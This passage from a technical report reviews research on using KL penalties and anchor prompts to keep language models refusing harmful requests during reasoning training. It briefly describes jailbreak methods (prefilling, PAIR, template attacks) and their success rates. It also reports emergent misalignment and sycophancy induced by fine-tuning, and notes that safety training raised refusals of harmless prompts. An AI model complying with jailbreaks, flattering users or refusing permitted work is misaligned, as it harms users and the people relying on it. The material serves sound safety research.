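$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{decision}} + a\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wording of refusals}} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{wording of compliance}}.$$

Suppose a model refuses as often as before but now opens every refusal with a sentence the reference would have used once in a million refusals. Its divergence is nearly 14 nats, three times that of a model that has switched from 99 percent refusal to full compliance without changing its wording. *SAFE-DRIFT* reports a similar mismatch between KL and benchmark scores in one comparison of data-selection methods. Its own method improved the scores on the reference tasks the most, but another method had the lowest held-out KL.

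### Reasoning models of 1.5 billion parameters

Kini and colleagues studied models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that developers had turned into reasoning models through reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, or distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They measured KL only for the 1.5-billion-parameter models, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the reference.

Kini and colleagues used three sets of prompts. News questions test whether a model declines to answer about events after its training data ends. Ethics questions ask for a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong". Toxicity prompts are offensive sentence openings that the model has to continue in about 150 words. For comparison, they also measured how far instruction tuning had moved the reference model from its pretrained version. All figures are in nats per answer.

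| Prompts | Instruction tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13.4 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 294 |
| Ethics, neutral instructions | 8.6 | 19.3 | 26.6 | 410 |
| Ethics, jailbreak instructions | 9.5 | 22.6 | 31.8 | 430 |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 23.4 | 346 | 357 | 474 |
| Toxicity, adversarial instructions | 18.9 | 345 | 352 | 474 |
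| Toxicity, told to avoid toxic text | 16.9 | 325 | 330 | 465 |

Kini and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes substantially more drift than instruction tuning. On the news questions, however, both the RL model and the distilled model drifted less than the pretrained model had during instruction tuning.

Answer length probably explains much of the contrast between rows, though the tables don't give answer lengths. If 150 words are about 200 tokens, 346 nats come to about 1.7 nats per token, or less if the model also wrote a reasoning trace. The supervised model reached 410 nats on questions that call for a verdict of one or two words. It probably wrote far more than the verdict, because so short an answer could hardly accumulate that much.

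For these small models, a larger KL on the toxicity prompts went with more toxic text. The average toxicity rating from Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, was 11.9 out of 100 for the instruct model, 23.6 for the RL model and 40.4 for the supervised model. Across different kinds of prompt, however, the number of nats is a poor guide to how much behavior changed. On news questions from after the cutoff, the RL model's refusal rate fell from 29.1 to 13.9 percent. That change requires a divergence of only 0.06 nats, but the measured divergence was 8.5. On the neutral ethics questions, the rate at which the model declined to give a verdict rose from 0 to 46.4 percent, with a divergence of 19.3 nats. On the toxicity prompts, the divergence was 346 nats, but the toxicity rating only doubled.

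### Averages over several models

Kini and colleagues report that, averaged over all model sizes, toxicity rose from 17.7 for instruct models to 31.4 for RL models, and the share of stereotyping answers rose from 4.9 to 14.4 percent. These averages don't show how individual models differ.

The toxicity baseline covers five instruct models, but the three RL models were trained from only two of those, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Compared with their own baselines, the RL models' average toxicity rose from 9.7 to 31.4, a larger increase than the published one. The stereotyping increase comes from a single model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from giving stereotyping answers 16 percent of the time to 43.0 percent, while the other two RL models in that test did so 0.0 and 0.2 percent of the time and did not get worse.

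Kini and colleagues report that the safety score fell from 80 to 20 percent on HADES, a set of adversarial prompts that ask for harmful content. The comparison is between instruct and distilled models, so it is not evidence about reinforcement learning. They did not measure KL on the HADES prompts, and they describe their KL analysis as diagnostic, not causal.

### Drift inherited from distillation

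Kini and colleagues use DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview as the RL model in the KL tables and treat its divergence from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the effect of reinforcement learning. However, according to Agentica's model card and the post in which Luo, Tan and colleagues introduced the model, its developers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-1.5B, the distilled model that Kini and colleagues list separately. The divergence therefore also includes the changes made by distillation.

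The behavior of the three models points the same way.

| Behavior of the 1.5-billion-parameter models | Instruct | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity rating, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity rating, told to avoid toxic text | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Stereotyping answers, neutral instructions | 16.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| Stereotyping answers, general jailbreak | 6.0% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
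| Declines news questions after the cutoff | 29.1% | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| Declines to give an ethics verdict | 0% | 49.8% | 46.4% |

Nearly all of the change had happened by the distilled stage. Reinforcement learning then moved these measures by at most about 4 points, in both directions. According to Luo and colleagues, it also raised accuracy on the competition problems of AIME 2024 from 28.8 to 43.1 percent. Elcock and colleagues also found small shifts after RLVR. But none of the six measures covers harmful requests, and the distilled model may have had less safety behavior left to lose.

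In one check, Kini and colleagues found a similar toxicity rating, 23.9, in Agentica's *DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview*, a model trained on programming. They inferred that reinforcement learning itself was responsible, not the mathematics data. But its model card lists the same distilled model as the starting point that the mathematics-trained model used. That distilled model already scored 23.3, so the two models trained from it would be expected to have similar ratings.

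Sampling answers from DeepScaleR and scoring them under the distilled model it came from would measure how far reinforcement learning moved the model. Subtracting the distilled model's divergence from the instruct model from DeepScaleR's doesn't measure this, because KL divergences don't add up. Two models that each diverge from a reference by 350 nats can be very different from each other. The subtraction would even give a negative contribution here, since DeepScaleR is slightly closer to the instruct model than the distilled model is on all six sets of prompts.

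### Predicting forgetting from the training task

Shenfeld and colleagues consider the set of earlier tasks too large to measure a model's drift on all of them, so they looked for a quantity measurable on the new task that would predict forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, under dozens of settings. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept their benchmark scores almost unchanged, while the supervised models' scores fell much more.

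They compared many possible predictors of forgetting on a small image network. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, and tested how much it forgot about clothing. They made about 500 runs per method, counting intermediate checkpoints. The table shows, for each predictor, the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve explains.

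| Change measured | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL on the new task, original model first | 0.96 |
| KL on the new task, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight changes, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the activation changes, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

KL computed with the trained model first, as in the KL penalty, predicted forgetting almost as well as KL computed in the reverse order. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the network on labels chosen to reach perfect accuracy with the least possible KL, and it forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. This supports their view that the training algorithm affects forgetting only through the distribution the model ends up with. Individual updates that changed the answers on digits more also tended to point more nearly in the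 direction that increases errors on clothing. This hints at the mechanism, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they still cannot explain the tendency.

For the language models, the share of variation explained was 0.71. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives 0.96 when describing this result, but that figure is for the image network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. It estimated the KL on 100 evaluation examples per model and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and losses on other tasks, across all its models, methods and datasets. With that correlation, a linear fit explains only 0.27 of the variation. GRPO again had a smaller KL and smaller losses than supervised fine-tuning, but a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting.

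Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theory of why reinforcement learning changes the model so little. For rewards of 0 or 1, they prove that training without a penalty converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL from the starting model. For a single prompt, Dymetman derives the same limit for a penalty whose coefficient shrinks to zero. This would help explain why removing a tiny penalty often changes little. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof assumes that each round of training fits the successful answers almost exactly, and that the possible policies form a family of a special shape, which they acknowledge neural networks generally don't have. Moya and colleagues' analysis, in which some accepted answers crowd out others without a penalty, also suggests that real updates can reach a different policy.

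KL on the training task is a moderately good predictor of lost capabilities, and it separates supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning fairly reliably. We don't know whether it predicts lost refusals, because none of the six benchmarks tests whether a model declines a harmful request. The model with two prompts gives a reason to doubt that it does, since its KL on the capability prompt was the same whether the coupling preserved nearly all refusals or almost none. With one network and one pair of tasks, the coupling may stay roughly constant, and KL then tracks forgetting closely, as it did for the image network. The coupling varies across models and datasets, which would explain the weaker correlation in *Retaining by Doing*.

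Having too many earlier tasks to test is also less of a problem for refusals than for capabilities in general. A developer can collect a few hundred harmful requests and measure both the refusal rate and the KL on them throughout training, instead of inferring them from mathematics problems.

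## Applying the KL penalty to harmful prompts as well

A developer can add harmful requests, called anchor prompts, to training and apply the KL penalty to them without a reward. Training on mathematics alone leaves these penalty terms out of the objective, so including them means that losing refusals lowers the score. In tests of this and related methods, the protection was strong on prompts similar to the anchors and weaker on less similar ones.

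### The objective with anchor prompts

Let $H$ be the set of anchor prompts. The extended objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim H}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the KL penalty on the anchors, as $\beta$ does on the training prompts. Because the KL on the anchors is averaged separately, their penalty no longer depends on their share of the training prompts. In the earlier example, harmful prompts made up 0.1 percent of training, and a KL of 5 nats on each of them added a penalty of only 0.0005 in units of reward. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the same KL on each anchor adds a penalty of 0.5.

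A separate coefficient also lets a developer relax the penalty on capability prompts, where it can hinder learning. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes continuing to train a reasoning model from a partly trained checkpoint, with the original model still as the reference. A beta of only 0.001 pulled the policy back toward the original model until the KL divergence between them was near zero, and the policy's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems stopped improving. With anchors, beta could be zero on mathematics while $\lambda$ stayed large on harmful requests.

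In the earlier model with two weights, training ended with 40 percent refusals because nothing in the objective depended on $\theta_2$. If the harmful request becomes an anchor, the safe solution, $\theta_1 = 10$ and $\theta_2 = -5.8$, is the unique optimum for any positive $\lambda$. Both prompts are at their best values there, so there is no tradeoff between them.

Gradient ascent now reaches this solution, but refusals drop at first because the penalty has no effect until the policy has moved away from the reference. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the refusal rate falls to about 95 percent while the model learns the capability task, then climbs back toward 99 percent as $\theta_2$ adjusts.

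With only one weight, no safe solution exists, and the anchor forces a compromise. The table gives the optimum for an overlap of 0.5 and a beta of 0.1.

| $\lambda$ | Correct on the capability prompt | Refusals on the harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 98.6% | 92% |
| 1 | 95% | 96% |
| 10 | 85% | 98% |

Whether anchors reduce capability therefore depends on whether the network has spare directions for cancelling the side effects of training. Large networks probably have many, but anchors still reduce capability in experiments on real models.

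### Mixing pretraining data into reinforcement learning

OpenAI ran into the same problem with capabilities before anyone connected it to refusals. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes training GPT-3 on customers' prompts with a reward model and a KL penalty. These prompts were mostly requests for writing and brainstorming, and the trained model got worse at some standard benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuADv2 and DROP.

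The researchers tried two repairs. One was to raise beta, which lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on the two tests. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference gave similar results. The other was to add ordinary pretraining text to each update, through the term

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

Some values of $\gamma$ reversed the losses on both tests with little reduction in reward.

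Up to a constant, this term is $-\gamma$ times the forward KL from the distribution of pretraining text to the policy. So it works like a set of anchors, except that the target is human-written text instead of a frozen model's answers. A stronger penalty on customers' prompts failed where a penalty on other text succeeded, which suggests that the choice of prompts mattered more than the strength of the penalty. But the largest model still lagged behind GPT-3 on both reading tests and on translation.

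Other researchers still use a KL penalty to prevent forgetting. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) combines one with a supervised loss on the earlier fine-tuning data. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* studies the reverse of this report's problem, using a KL term to keep a model from forgetting mathematics while it learns chat tasks. With Qwen3-1.7B, raising the number of prompts per update in that term from 8 to 16 substantially improved retention, and going from 16 to 32 added little. A large coefficient slowed learning on the chat tasks, and a small one let mathematics performance decline.

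### Seven ways to use a small set of aligned answers

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested whether a small amount of data showing good behavior can stop a model's behavior from getting worse outside the task it is trained on. They used supervised fine-tuning on tasks known to have bad side effects, along with a set of aligned examples smaller than a quarter of the training data. These examples deliberately left out some of the situations in which the side effects appeared, since a developer can't foresee them all.

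In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Training on one narrow kind of bad answer like this causes emergent misalignment, in which the model starts behaving badly on unrelated questions too. The aim was a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions, which is a clean test of whether training can change one behavior and leave the rest alone. The aligned data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A judge model scored the trained model's answers from 0 to 100, and answers below 80 counted as misaligned.

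The other experiment is closer to ordinary capability training. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed a solution, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at this task and at a related operation absent from the data. It also became more sycophantic, confirming false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it answered correctly if asked directly. No training example contained this behavior. The aligned data here were corrections of users' mistakes about capital cities.

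They compared seven methods:

- adding the aligned examples to the training data, with or without extra weight;
- a KL penalty toward the starting model on the aligned examples;
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations on those examples;
- removing from each update the part that lies along the gradients of the aligned examples;
- Safe LoRA, which projects the weight changes onto directions associated with safety training;
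- direct preference optimization, using pairs of aligned and misaligned answers;
- O-LoRA, which confines the task and the aligned data to separate sets of weight changes.

For most methods they varied the strength and plotted task performance against alignment. No method removed the trade-off between the two. In the medical experiment, simply adding the 300 examples slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight improved alignment but reduced task performance. The KL penalty and direct preference optimization gave the best trade-offs, and longer training improved the KL penalty's trade-off further. In the arithmetic experiment, the KL penalty and the activation penalty did well, but gradient projection did best. The confidence intervals were wide, even with six training runs per method, so that ranking is uncertain.

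Part of the gap between adding examples and penalizing KL on them may come from the source of the answers. Supervised training on answers from the reference model has the same average gradient as a forward KL penalty. But when the answers come from elsewhere, supervised training also pulls the model toward another author's wording, while the KL penalty only opposes change.

Azarbal and colleagues also found that a model can overfit to the aligned examples, behaving well on them and badly elsewhere. They reproduced this in a toy task, in which a Gemma model learned to name a color from a point and a trigger word from categories such as foods, animals and emotions. After they retrained the model to swap the colors when the trigger word expressed a positive emotion, its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding examples for a single food word fixed that word but not the other foods.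 With five words from one category, accuracy also began to recover in other categories. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the retrained ones, recovered slowest.

The toy task tested added examples, not a KL penalty, so it doesn't show that a penalty overfits as badly. But the choice of aligned data mattered a great deal in the main experiments. A more varied safety dataset worked better than the 300 general examples. In the arithmetic experiment, only aligned examples about greatest common divisors stopped sycophancy on that topic.

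### Penalizing the training prompts or anchoring other prompts

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared a KL penalty on the training prompts with several ways of mixing in other data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each mixing method added harmless examples equal to 5 percent of the training data. In one variant, the original model wrote the answers in these examples. Averaged over samples, training on those answers is a forward KL penalty toward the original model on the harmless prompts.

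The table shows the published scores averaged over the four datasets. An answer counts as misaligned here only if its alignment score is below 30 and it is reasonably coherent.

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the training topic | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty on the training prompts | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
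| Random harmless examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Harmless prompts, original model's answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| Harmless examples selected by a score | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

All four methods removed about nine-tenths of the misalignment on general questions. The KL penalty on the training prompts also halved what the model learned from its training data, while the mixing methods left that unchanged. The selection score favors examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, and Kaczér and colleagues then removed refusals from the selection. Harmless anchors without refusals were therefore enough to prevent most of the damage on general questions. There were only 24 of these questions, all open-ended, so the result doesn't establish that the model still refused harmful requests.

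The KL penalty on the training prompts prevented models from learning some tasks. On algebra problems in which the symbols for operations had swapped meanings, models trained without the penalty reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, while models trained with it stayed at 0 or 1 percent. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model had hardly seen. In a small GRPO test on school mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 66.3 to 90.7 percent without a penalty, and to 87.7 percent with one at a beta of 0.1. Alternating with batches of harmless supervised data, which made up a fifth of the mixture, gave 93.7 percent.

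These results look more favorable to mixing than those of Azarbal and colleagues, although both groups added roughly 300 examples. Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from a wider range of topics. They also counted far fewer answers as misaligned, since an answer scoring 50 would count as misaligned under Azarbal and colleagues' test but not under theirs.

The protection may last only while the penalty is applied, so a developer who anchors refusals during one stage of training might have to anchor them in every later stage. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and others in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but a little further training without the penalty brought it back.

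### A teacher that is safer than the reference

An anchor preserves the reference model's behavior, good or bad. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead changed the target in their method, OPSA, described in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*.

1. The developer freezes a copy of the model as the teacher and gives it extra instructions, which the model in training never sees. For harmful requests, these instructions encourage refusal. For harmless ones, they encourage a helpful answer.
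2. The model in training answers each prompt in its own words.
3. At each token of that answer, training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities for the next token and the model's.

So the target on a harmful prompt $x$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c, x)$, where $c$ is the extra instructions, rather than $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$. The method depends on the model already being able to refuse when given the right instructions. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 sets of instructions and chose the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. In a comparison of three sets on three models, instructions that did this more often also led to fewer harmful answers after training.

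They applied OPSA to five reasoning models. The harmfulness column averages three collections of harmful requests, and the reasoning column averages five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The last column gives refusals on a set of harmless prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Reasoning score, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
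| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% → 15.4% | 51.7 → 48.0 | 0.2% → 7.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% → 3.9% | 71.4 → 72.0 | 0% → 20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% → 1.9% | 84.0 → 86.6 | 0.5% → 11.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% → 32.3% | 61.2 → 60.9 | 0.5% → 8.7% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% → 8.8% | 73.0 → 71.8 | 0.5% → 8.1% |

Harmful answers fell sharply and reasoning hardly suffered, except in the smallest model. As the last column shows, every model also refused many more harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues correctly emphasize that models trained with OPSA refused fewer of these on average than models trained with ThinkSafe, a method that trains on fixed answers the model wrote under similar instructions. Both sets of models refused far more than the starting models did.

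In OPSA's test on 500 harmful requests, the divergence between the teacher and the smallest Qwen model was highest in the first 10 tokens of the answer and faded after about 30. It was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Here", which open a compliant answer. The KL term contributes little to the update where the teacher and model agree, so most of the change falls on the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

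Fu and colleagues applied the method to models that had already finished their reasoning training, so they measured how well it repairs safety, not how well the same term would protect refusals during capability training. Azarbal and colleagues tested protection during training, but with supervised fine-tuning. A direct experiment would run RLVR on mathematics with and without harmful anchors, then measure refusals on requests outside the anchor set.

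### Harmful requests unlike the anchors

Anchors can protect other harmful requests only through the shared weights that also caused the drift. In the model with two weights, suppose another harmful request, which isn't an anchor, has log-odds of complying equal to $-4.6 + 0.5\,\theta_1 + s\,\theta_2$. Without anchors, the model refuses this request 40 percent of the time for any $s$, but with the original request as an anchor, the refusal rate depends on $s$.

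| $s$, the request's dependence on $\theta_2$ | Refusals after anchored training |
|---|---|
| 0.87, as for the anchor | 99% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 0 | 40% |
| −0.5 | 4% |

Requests that depend on the weights in the same way as the anchor keep their refusals. A request that doesn't depend on the second weight gets no protection, and one that depends on it in the opposite way ends up less protected than with no anchor. Using many varied anchors makes the last two cases less likely, because the penalty then covers every weight direction that affects at least one anchor. This fits Azarbal and colleagues' finding that varied data protected better than narrow data.

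Jailbreak phrasings are the most obvious requests to fall outside an anchor set, because attackers design them to look unlike ordinary harmful requests. Fu and colleagues tested four kinds of attack after OPSA. Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer, stopped working altogether on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, as one would expect, since the attack and OPSA act on the same early tokens. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers, still succeeded in 12.8 percent of attempts on Qwen3-8B, compared with 29.8 percent before training and 8.6 percent after ThinkSafe.

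An average attack success rate can also overstate the protection, because an attacker can try every template on the same request. Jailbreak templates written by people succeeded in only 0.7 percent of attempts on Qwen3-8B after OPSA, but at least one template worked for 61.6 percent of the harmful requests.

A developer can add known jailbreak phrasings to the anchors, but this helps only with phrasings that the reference already refuses.

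### Direction, timing and cost

The extended objective above uses the reverse KL, with the policy first, on the anchors. The opposite direction is also possible, and it behaves differently after refusals have fallen. For a harmful prompt with two answers, let $q$ be the policy's probability of complying and $p$ the reference's. With $\lambda$ at 1, the pull on the policy's log-odds of complying is

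$$q(1-q)\Big[\log\tfrac{q}{1-q} - \log\tfrac{p}{1-p}\Big] \;\text{ for the reverse KL,} \qquad q - p \;\text{ for the forward KL.}$$

| Policy complies (reference: 1%) | Pull of the reverse KL | Pull of the forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The reverse KL resists early drift more than twice as strongly as the forward KL, but the forward KL is much better at restoring refusals the model has already lost. OPSA uses an equal mixture of both. A mixture would also suit anchors, because a developer might not notice drift early.

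The timing of the penalty may matter too. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* that, in supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty on the training data, applying the penalty early in training kept out unwanted traits better than applying it late.

The forward KL also takes less compute. A developer can sample the reference's answers to the anchors once and reuse them throughout training, whereas the reverse KL needs new answers from the current policy at every step. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* uses 8 prompts per update to limit the compute spent generating answers, although 16 retained more. Scoring the answers adds overhead too, because it requires the reference's probabilities. *RLP* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning during pretraining, reports that a KL term toward a fixed reference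 increased memory use and the time per step.

Memory is less of a problem if training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Switching the adapter off restores the reference model, so the developer doesn't need a second copy, and Kaczér and colleagues call the extra overhead negligible. Pretraining text added more overhead for OpenAI, whose training took twice as long with eight times as much of it as reinforcement learning data.

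A penalty on weight changes would need no anchors or answers, but it can't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones unless the developer knows which weights the refusals depend on.

### Improvements that anchors prevent

An anchor opposes every change in the answers to its prompts, including improvements. If the reference refuses a legitimate medical question because it sounds dangerous, anchoring that question preserves the mistake. *Safety Instincts* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to make models safer, shows that the penalty can also limit safety gains. With a beta of 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7 percent of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a general reasoning benchmark. With a beta of 0.005, it kept its general abilities but resisted 98.3 percent of attacks.

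One way to avoid this is to apply the penalty only to good answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* does something similar for mathematics, using a forward KL over correct answers only. For refusals, the penalty would average $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the reference's refusals. Its optimum is the reference conditioned on refusing, so the model keeps the reference's ways of refusing and stops complying altogether. This requires a classifier to tell refusals from compliance, and the classifier's errors become part of the target.

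A developer with a classifier can also reward safe answers directly. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) does this by training on harmful and harmless prompts in the same reinforcement learning run. A moderation model scores answers to the harmful prompts, and a general preference model scores answers to the harmless ones. The run multiplies each score by a format check, so a well-formatted answer earns no reward unless it is also good. It also includes ambiguous prompts to keep the model from refusing too much.

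A safety reward can make the policy safer than the reference model, which the KL penalty alone can't do. But it also brings back the risk that the policy finds answers the moderation model wrongly accepts. The KL penalty works without any judgment of which answers are safe, as long as the reference model already behaves well on the anchor prompts.
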